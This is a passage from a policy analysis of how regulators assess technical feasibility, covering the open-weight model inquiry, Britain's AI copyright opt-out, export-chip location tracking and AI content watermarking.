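Agencies also ask for comments before they draft anything. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, prepared the report. In February 2024 it published its questions and allowed 30 days for answers.

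NTIA asked what should count as an "open" or "widely available" model, and how the risks of such models compare with those of models that stay on a company's servers. It also asked about their benefits for research and competition, technical ways to manage the risks, the legal powers the government might use, and how policy could keep up with changing technology. It received more than 300 comments.

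In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks, and leaving the models alone. It recommended monitoring. Its analysis focused on marginal risk, the danger that a downloadable model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, if people can learn to make a poison equally well from a library book, restricting a model that provides the same instructions prevents little harm. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but also too little evidence to rule out future restrictions.

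Restrictions would also certainly have burdened researchers and small companies, and foreign developers could have kept releasing their own models. But a model's release is irreversible, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to restrict future models. Much of this concerned institutional feasibility, because the government would need staff who could test models and judge the results.

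The comments informed NTIA's report but did not lead to a binding rule, and the inquiry is over. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called on the government to encourage open models, and federal policy has since favoured them.

### Who comments, and with what effect

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of influence through comments, examined 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, while other commenters had no comparable effect. This may be because companies supply more of the technical detail that an agency has to answer, or because agencies simply give more weight to business. The study was not about AI, and the rules it examined drew fewer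 than 60 comments each on average, fewer than most consultations on AI receive.

Research on AI policy relies more on opinion. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. The interviews show what experts worry about, but they don't measure how often a comment changed a clause.

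India's case partly fits the finding on business influence. Companies got the 10% label removed, and officials credited them in explaining the change. But WITNESS, which doesn't run a social media platform, had also asked for this. The same companies failed to stop the three-hour deadline, partly because they had no chance to comment on it. A count of successful requests would leave out this failure because it covers only what was in the draft.

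The number of comments on a draft rule is little evidence of whether the rule is technically feasible. Ten thousand copies of a letter may show a minister that a policy is unpopular, as in Britain's consultation on AI and copyright, but they contain only one argument. Fake comments can also inflate the count. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million.

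Language models make this kind of fraud harder to spot, because every letter can have its own wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance, more than half of all the comments submitted. People whom Weiss asked to pick out the machine-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew his comments.

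A detailed letter from a real company can also mislead. BSA urged India to accept C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, as one way to comply. Adobe and Microsoft, both BSA members, had helped found the group that develops the standard. The advice may still be good. WITNESS also recommended C2PA, though it too had taken part in developing it.

Some of BSA's claims are easy to check. Anyone with an editing program can test whether cropping removes a visible label. BSA's claim that developers cannot police how customers use a model is harder to check because it depends on contracts and product designs that outsiders cannot see. The letter includes no test results or examples. MeitY could have asked BSA for both, along with the date and error rates of each test. It could have asked for the same evidence from its own officials, who were just as confident that the tools already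 worked.

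## The British copyright opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train AI models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. It admitted that the methods of opting out were not yet good enough, whereas Indian officials insisted that the tools for labelling AI content already worked. The British government stopped backing the proposal in March 2026.

### A policy with a technical condition

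Developers train large models on billions of texts, pictures and recordings, which they usually have to copy. In Britain, copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. Developers and owners disagreed about whether any existing exception covered AI training. The government set out four options in the Intellectual Property Office's consultation paper *Copyright and AI* (2024).

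| Option | Rule for developers | The government's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change in the law | Prolongs the legal uncertainty for both sides |
| 1 | A licence in every case, even for models trained abroad and offered in Britain | Gives owners control but could drive AI investment, and some models, away |
| 2 | Free to copy for data mining, with few or no restrictions | Leaves owners without control or payment |
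| 3 | Free to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out; more disclosure of training data | Preferred |

Option 3 resembled an exception the EU had adopted in 2019. An owner who opted out could still sell a licence, so the government hoped the policy would give developers more material and owners more income.

The preferred option could take effect only when "effective, proportionate, and accessible technological solutions are in place". The government also promised not to introduce the exception without widely adopted opt-out standards. It did not say how many crawlers would have to obey a signal before the signal counted as effective, or who would decide.

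### How an owner opts out

Most websites that opt out use a text file called robots.txt. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them automatically, is supposed to read this file first. Two lines are enough to keep a crawler called ExampleBot away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. By late 2024, more than half of news publishers were using one to ask the main AI crawlers to stay out, according to the Intellectual Property Office.

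Other signals attach to a single work. A photographer can put a "do not train" tag in the metadata of a picture file, and the tag stays with the file when it is copied to other sites. Owners can also list their works in a central register, which developers can check against the material they hold, including works they collected before the owner opted out. But someone has to build and run the register, and developers have to use it.

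### One photograph on three other sites

Suppose a photographer blocks AI crawlers from their own website and tags a picture "do not train". Three other sites then repost it:

- A magazine keeps the tag and blocks AI crawlers.
- A hobby blog keeps the tag but has no robots.txt file.
- A social media platform strips the tag during upload and lets crawlers in.

The photographer did everything right but controls none of the three sites. A developer who obeys only robots.txt will collect the picture from the blog and the platform. A developer who also reads tags will skip the blog but still collect the picture from the platform, and one copy is enough for training.

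Popular works are even harder to protect because they are reposted more often. If each repost independently had a 90% chance of carrying a signal that crawlers obey, the chance that all of them did would be about 73% (0.9³) for three reposts and about 12% for 20.

The Intellectual Property Office saw this problem and suggested that an opt-out might cover every copy of a work, marked or not. Developers would then have to recognise the unmarked picture on the platform. Software can do this for some kinds of work. BPI, the record labels' association, pointed out that matching software had removed protected music from a dataset before the audio model Stable Audio Open was trained.

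Developers wanted a narrower rule, under which an opt-out would count only if it was in place when they collected the work. OpenAI warned that otherwise each new training run would need a legal review, leading to "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". The narrower rule would be much easier to follow, but it would not help a photographer whose picture was already in a training set. The government therefore had to decide which copies an opt-out should cover, and from when, before it could judge whether the opt-out was technically feasible.

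### Disobedient crawlers and overburdened artists

The Intellectual Property Office wrote in 2024 that AI developers generally respect robots.txt. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, replied that some developers disguise their crawlers as reputable bots or human readers and switch internet addresses to avoid blocks. Robots.txt is only a request, but websites can also block crawlers. Since July 2025, the network company Cloudflare has offered a service that blocks AI crawlers by default, but it can't protect copies of a website's content on sites without such a service.

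Robots.txt also gives owners too little choice. It applies to a site or part of a site and cannot reserve rights in an individual work. It cannot specify what a crawler may do with the material either. For example, a newspaper may want search engines to list its articles but not want anyone to train a model on them.

Opting out also takes time. Some web hosts let customers block AI crawlers by ticking a box, but an illustrator with 20 years of work on dozens of sites has a much larger task. The Creators' Rights Alliance called opt-outs "significantly burdensome" for individual creators and "impossible" for large volumes of works. Start-ups worried about the cost of reading and obeying several kinds of opt-out signal.

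### No agreed vocabulary

A common set of terms would let an owner state a preference once, in a form every crawler can process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to write one. The group aimed to finish in August 2025. That month, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) described a reasonable level of consensus. One of the draft's editors is on Open Future's staff. The group then failed to agree on a final text. By November it was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), and had moved its deadline to August 2026.

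The group made progress partly by removing terms that members could not agree on. In the draft of August 19, 2026, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define just two uses, AI training and search. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data would write:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

Many publishers also worry about AI search tools that fetch an article and summarise it for the reader. Under the draft's definitions, this is neither training, because it doesn't change the model, nor search, because search excludes summaries. Publishers therefore have no term for refusing it. The British government mentioned this gap in March, and it remained five months later.

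According to the draft, the working group has not reached consensus even on these two definitions. If a crawler finds conflicting signals, the strictest one applies, but this rule doesn't help if the crawler never finds a signal or cannot read it. The draft also leaves recipients free to ignore the preferences.

Any competent programmer could make a crawler read the opt-out syntax. It is harder to get publishers, search companies and AI developers to agree on what the words should cover, because their commercial interests conflict.

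A regulator can sometimes avoid this problem by dealing with one company. In June 2026, Britain's competition authority required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Google controls both its crawler and its search engine, so it can offer this choice without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree on a vocabulary.

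### How the government checked its proposal

The consultation ran for ten weeks, until February 25, 2025, and drew 11,520 responses. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 81% of respondents wanted licences to be required in all cases, 10% wanted no change, and only 3%, or roughly 350, chose the government's preferred option. Most responses came from the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. The government counted each of these separately, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether opt-out tools work.

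The detailed answers were more useful, and supplied the examples of stripped metadata, disguised crawlers and repeated legal reviews.

In November and December 2025 the government held four technical working group meetings. One group, chaired by Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the culture department, discussed opt-out tools. Some members preferred tags on individual works because they allow finer control, while others favoured signals for whole sites. The meeting followed a rule against attributing remarks to speakers. This may have encouraged members to speak frankly, but it also means readers of the government's summary cannot tell which claims came from engineers and which from lobbyists.

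The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 21 witnesses in its own inquiry, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). In its report of March 6, 2026, the committee advised the government to rule out the opt-out exception for commercial training and put licensing first, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). In its own report 12 days later, the government promised to consider the committee's findings, so the Lords' report probably came too late to change the decision.

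### A report required by law

Parliament had forced the government to publish its report. While the consultation was open, the Lords and the Commons were arguing over AI and copyright in a data bill. The bill went back and forth until they reached a compromise, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, both by March 18, 2026. The report had to cover, among other subjects, technical measures and standards for controlling how developers use works.

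A requirement like this helps a legislature because it sets a date and prevents ministers from skipping an awkward technical question that the law names. Members who lack the votes to defeat a policy may still win enough support to demand evidence about it.

The government that had proposed the opt-out also wrote the report, and its evidence on tools is mostly descriptive. The section on technical tools explains the main types and their weaknesses, then summarises the views of respondents and the working group. It concludes that current tools "do not support all right holders' needs" and that adoption and compliance remain difficult. It doesn't describe any trial in which officials measured how often crawlers obey robots.txt or tags survive reposting. Researchers could have measured both by placing marked files on test websites and platforms. Parliament could have asked for such a test in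 the Act.

### Why the government changed its mind

The government gave three reasons for dropping its preference: strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. The missing evidence was mainly economic. Officials did not know, for example, whether a new exception would attract much AI investment to Britain. The government did not list the limits of the tools as a separate reason, although many of the creators who objected had called the opt-out impractical.

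Technical feasibility cannot explain why the government stopped preferring the opt-out when it did. The government had described most of the same weaknesses in December 2024, when it still preferred the opt-out. By March 2026 the tools had, if anything, improved, and the government welcomed their progress. Under its own condition, it could have kept the policy and waited for better tools.

Better opt-out tools would not have satisfied the opponents either. UK Music, an industry body, objected to any system that assumed consent, however easy it was to refuse. Several AI developers thought engineers could make opting out easy, but worried that so many owners would then do it that the exception would leave developers with too little material.

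Feasibility still mattered because it could affect how many copyright owners opted out. The government considered one outcome in which many did and another in which few did, partly because opting out was too difficult. It could not say which was more likely, so it could not forecast how much material developers would gain or how much licensing income owners would lose.

On this evidence, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out because of political opposition, and the poor state of the tools strengthened the opponents' case. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, later called the opt-out "unworkable", according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The government did not go as far as calling it unworkable when it gave its own reasons.

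### What has happened since

The government has not replaced the opt-out with another policy. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said in March that it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The government has not formally ruled any option out. Copyright law is unchanged, so developers who copy protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally need a licence. Those who train abroad are subject to the law of the country where they make the copies.

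Courts may still settle part of the dispute. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image model trained abroad. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because there was no evidence that it contained Getty's pictures. Getty has appealed, but Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, expects the case to leave other questions open.

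The government chose to encourage good practice on opt-out tools and keep regulation under review. It also promised to review how creators can control their works online, including through technical standards. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked in a letter of October 13, 2026 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) when the government would publish this review and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

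## What companies know: tracking exported AI chips

Testing whether an exported AI chip can report its location is much harder for outsiders than testing opt-out signals, which British officials could have done with their own website. The chip's ability to report its location depends on secret keys and low-level software that its designer controls. The US Congress has faced this problem since May 2025 with the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at detecting advanced AI chips smuggled to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, probably knows better than anyone whether the bill's requirements would work, but it would also have to meet them.

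US export controls bar Chinese buyers from the most powerful AI chips, so smugglers buy them elsewhere. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China, then disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

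The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), names three kinds. Inspectors can visit the data centre and count the chips. A company headquartered in the United States that keeps continuous control of its chips can certify that it has accounted for all of them. The third kind has the chip exchange signals with a trusted server. Inspections and certificates need no new technology, so the argument over feasibility is mostly about the signals.

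### Locating a chip by signal delay

A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

*d* = *vt* / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in empty space, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. In optical fibre light travels about a third more slowly, which lowers the limit to roughly 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, because a smuggler could send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost full speed.

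If the nearest Chinese territory is 2,000 km from a landmark server in Malaysia, a reply within 13 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km. Congested networks, indirect cables and slow software all add delay, and anyone who controls the chip's connection can add more on purpose, but nobody can make the signal arrive early. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A server in Shanghai could not show that a chip is outside China, because a smuggler could delay the reply from a chip in the same city.

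The method can only confirm that a chip is outside China. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be in China, switched off or badly connected, and someone has to find out which. Landmark servers also have to be close to the data centres they check. In a data centre 150 km from the Chinese border, a chip would have to sign and return its answer within one millisecond, even to a server in the same building.

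The chip needs a key that nobody can copy. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer with the key in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. The chip also needs software that signs promptly and a network connection, which rules out data centres that operators keep off the internet. Developers could also get around the controls by using chips abroad remotely, which even a perfect location check would not detect. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

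*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey of hardware controls, rates software-based methods of locating chips by signal delay as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Versions built into the hardware with strong protection against tampering still require research and development. Physical inspections get the top rating, "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously.

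The survey cites an estimate that a software system with several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a higher estimate from Grunewald's institute of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, or about $25,000 per server. Both estimates are far less than the value of the smuggled chips.

These ratings depend on published work, so the survey could not take into account any system that Nvidia has not described in public, whether the system works or Nvidia tried it and abandoned it.

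### What the companies and their critics said

Representative Bill Foster, who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

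In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, Transformer reported. They argued that nobody had tested location checks across the world's data centres or against people trying to defeat them. Their argument is compatible with what Foster had said. Researchers had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, but checking a chip's location is much easier when its owner cooperates than when a smuggler has it.

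Other objections had nothing to do with engineering. In September, ITI, a technology trade association, warned that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free". Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips will distrust them more if the tracking works well. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify locations and objected only to the government requiring it.

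In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A tool for customers is weak evidence that the bill's duty is feasible, because a smuggler has good reason not to run it. But the tool does make it harder to argue that reporting a chip's location is new.

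The industry did not soften its public position. On March 3, 2026, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said the association could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026)). By then the House had been working for months with a draft that also allowed inspections and certificates. The association's objection still had some merit, because the Commerce Department would choose among the methods and could require signals.

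In June 2026, six firms that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology urged Congress to pass the bill. They predicted that it would bring chipmakers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A tracking requirement could also bring these firms customers, so their confidence deserves as much suspicion as the chipmakers' doubts.

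In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do what the bill required. He said they "never put anything in writing," but when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

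Foster's account is plausible but has little support. Foster understands chips well enough to follow the discussion but also sponsors the bill, and nobody else has described the conversations. The word "this" is also vague. A company might easily get chips to report their country when the owner cooperates, yet not know how to stop a determined smuggler from faking the answer. Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

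Huang gave the strongest public evidence three weeks later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", which is well beyond what Nvidia had been willing to tell Reuters a year earlier. But the statement gives no error rate, does not specify whether a customer can switch the software off, and does not mention the Chip Security Act. At the hearing, Huang also conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

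### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced it in the House, and in June he offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares the original text (Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*), the committee's version (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) and the June text (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

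| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026, committee | June 2026, amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year, after a feasibility report by day 210 |
| Feasibility clause | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment | Same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" | Same as May 2025, and only as far as the feasibility report's recommendations allow |
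| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce "shall" require them within two more years | Commerce "may" require them | Commerce "may" require them |

Rehman points out that under the March text, better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes. The text also says only that Commerce "may" require them, so it never has to.

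The feasibility clause in all three versions is unusual because it fixes a date. The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, whereas South Korea's clause lets a duty grow as methods improve. Techniques developed later have to wait for the study of further mechanisms. Someone will also have to decide what was feasible on the effective date, and Commerce may not know about the best system if it is an unpublished one at Nvidia.

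Some of these changes are consistent with doubts about feasibility. Transformer reported that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, while Grunewald's institute estimated that existing tracking features could be rolled out in as little as six months. The July 2025 redraft doubled the deadline to one year and stated that the bill does not direct Commerce to require hardware-based location verification. It also added inspections, which work in data centres with no internet connection. The redraft's other change, ruling out any reading of the bill that would require a "kill switch", responds to foreign customers' fears about American control and has little to do with technical feasibility.

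The redraft is dated July 15, six days before the trade groups sent their letter, so the letter cannot have caused these changes. The same groups may have lobbied earlier, however. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence. No official explanation is known, and a company would welcome a longer deadline whether it was worried about engineering or sales.

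The June amendment comes closest to what the trade groups had asked for. Commerce would first have to issue a report recommending mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. It would then have to publish draft rules by day 270, 60 days after the report, and finish them within a year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. Handling competitiveness through a separate waiver is sensible because a company worried about its sales can argue for a waiver on those grounds and has less reason to present a commercial problem as a technical one.

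But the feasibility study has the same weakness as Congress's own inquiries, because the amendment tells Commerce to seek the views of chip companies and outside experts but does not require the companies to hand over designs or test results for the study. Commerce would later get the power to demand information for a register of exported chips, but that power is meant for enforcement.

### The annual defence bill

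Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has enacted every year for more than half a century. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that three chip measures could be added to the bill, and Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act among three chip-security bills under consideration. Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

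The Chip Security Act will probably become law soon, but as of December 4 the negotiators had not released the final text, so it is not clear which version of the feasibility clause will survive.

Scandals have done more than engineering to advance the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill gained new urgency when, a week before the committee vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By December, senators were asking about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. These cases are good evidence that people are evading the export controls, but they have no bearing on whether a signed reply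 from a chip can be trusted.

### Getting at what companies know

Congress can put executives under oath, which makes an outright lie riskier because they could be prosecuted. Huang's concession about smuggling differs sharply from the "no evidence" claim of 2025. But a careful witness can testify about beliefs, which are hard to disprove. Huang did this on the central point when he wrote, "It is my belief that NVIDIA has not sold restricted chips" to customers it thought were diverting them. A chief executive may also not know how well software like Fleet Intelligence resists tampering. Senators would learn more from the engineers who built it, if they asked which chips it runs on, how often it misidentifies the country a chip is in, and what happens when a customer blocks it.

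Two days before the Senate hearing, House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. A company can discuss trade secrets more freely in a private session, but independent engineers then can't spot wrong answers.

Documents are harder to slant than testimony. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company about possible smuggling. Scott announced at the hearing that Nvidia would have to preserve its records. The same powers could be used to obtain design documents and test logs. If Nvidia's representatives told Foster the truth, its engineers have probably written down how the company would track exported chips.

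A demonstration gives legislators concrete evidence, but it can prove too little. The H100 demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google, which suggests that governments would not need to build a new network, but nobody tried to cheat during it. The trade groups objected that controlled demonstrations do not reflect large-scale use. They are right, but nobody can test a system at full scale before it is deployed, so taken literally their objection would block any new requirement.

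A trial in a few dozen volunteer data centres would be a reasonable compromise. Its most important result would be the share of legitimately located chips that fail the check. Suppose there are a million exported chips, 10,000 of which are in China and cannot pass. If 2% of the others fail because of faults or slow connections, Commerce gets 29,800 alarms, of which only about a third are real. If 0.1% fail, it gets about 11,000, of which more than 90% are real. The same arithmetic applies to the lie detectors that OTA assessed. Commerce could handle the alarms much more easily at the lower failure rate, but people outside the companies that run such software probably don't know which rate is more realistic.

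Independent attackers should then try to beat the system. All three versions of the bill call for an estimate of what it would cost to defeat further mechanisms on a large scale, which is a better test than whether anyone can defeat them at all. A location check is effective if faking one chip's location costs more than the chip is worth. But the study containing this estimate is due only after the first mechanisms become compulsory.

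Outsiders cannot run such tests entirely on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the H100 checks for a valid signature on its firmware, its built-in software, before starting up. A government laboratory could buy the chips and attack them, but it would need Nvidia to sign any new location firmware it wanted to test. Congress could make that cooperation a condition of export licences. It could also give companies a reason to volunteer, such as the faster licences suggested in the July 2025 redraft for chips with enhanced security. Companies would have less reason to keep quiet about their tracking if they expected to sell more chips by proving that it works.

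## Laboratory research: marking AI-generated content

Researchers can test a watermark without a company's permission, which they would need to test Nvidia's chips. Several watermarking methods are public, and so are models to try them on. Anyone with suitable computers can mark text or pictures, damage them and see whether the mark survives. Lawmakers can use this evidence when they write rules that require AI-generated content to be marked. The broadest such rule in the EU is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers text, images, audio and video, and requires companies to mark what their systems generate and make the marks detectable.

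### Signed records and watermarks

A company can attach a mark to a file as a signed record or hide a mark in the content. A signed record is a note in the file's metadata, such as a statement that an AI system made a picture. The company's software computes a short code from the picture and the note and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the note. C2PA, the standard that BSA and WITNESS recommended to India, works this way. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU's terms for signed records.

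Like the "do not train" tags in the British copyright debate, these records are easily lost by accident, and they are trivial to remove on purpose (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark). Taking a screenshot is enough to remove them. So although a valid record is strong evidence that a picture came from a particular system, a missing record is hardly evidence of where the picture came from.

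A watermark goes into the content itself. In a picture, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another learns to detect the change. The mark can survive a screenshot, because the screenshot copies the pixels. But detection is statistical, so the detector can miss a mark or wrongly find one in an ordinary photograph.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no metadata or pixels, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model often has several acceptable next words. After "the meeting was", for example, it might write "long" or "lengthy". In a basic design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the generator slightly favours words from one half. A detector with the same key counts the favoured words.

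In a text of *T* words written without the key, about half will come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*T*/4). If the detector finds *g* favoured words, it calculates

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose 130 of 200 words come from the favoured half. Then *z* = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, so this is strong evidence of a watermark. In a text of 20 words, 13 favoured words are the same share, 65%, but *z* is only about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked text in eight would score that high by chance, so this is weak evidence. At a constant share of 65%, *z* equals 0.3√*T*, so a text must be four times as long to double the score.

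Editing also weakens the evidence gradually. If someone replaces half of the 200 words without knowing the key, about 65 of the remaining 100 words and 50 of the 100 new ones will be favoured. The total falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1, a score that about one unmarked text in 50 would reach.

Some texts also leave the generator little choice of words. Only one continuation is right after "2 + 2 =", and much computer code is almost as constrained. Forcing favoured words into such text would cause mistakes, so a generator that stays accurate leaves hardly any mark.

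Google has used a more refined watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. The model draws several candidate words in its usual way, and the key determines which one wins a knockout tournament. In its least intrusive setting, this changes only the source of randomness, so any single answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. Anthropic adopted a version in August 2026. The approach goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

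### Results for text, images, audio and video

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. It recognised 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. It did little better than guessing on code.

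The watermark's effect on the quality of the prose was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs of the same model. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct solutions by about three percentage points for one model and made no clear difference for the other.

These detection rates are low, but they may understate what the companies can do. Nemecek and colleagues used fairly small models, default settings and a simple detector. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how it calibrates its detector, so outsiders can't tell how much better the commercial versions are.

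Most text watermarks survive light editing, but rewriting a passage with another model weakens them considerably, and translation can remove them. Nemecek and colleagues also describe a theoretical limit, which is that an attacker who can judge quality and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. The attacker keeps making small changes and discards those that make the text worse, until little of the original wording is left. Removal may still be expensive or difficult in some cases, but a law can't sensibly require a text watermark that nobody can remove.

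Images are easier to watermark, because even a small picture has many thousands of pixels to spread the mark across. Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues compared a version of Google's system for outside partners with other methods, setting each to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Google's version missed the fewest marks on average after a range of edits, though Google was testing its own product. The paper reports that researchers hardly agree on which edits to test, so results from different studies are difficult to compare.

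Whether an audio watermark survives editing depends heavily on the watermarking method and the edit. *CRAW* (2026) introduces a new watermark and compares it with five others on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers cut off the start of a clip, scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. AudioSeal, an established method, scored 0.10 after a cut at the start but almost 1 after a cut in the middle.

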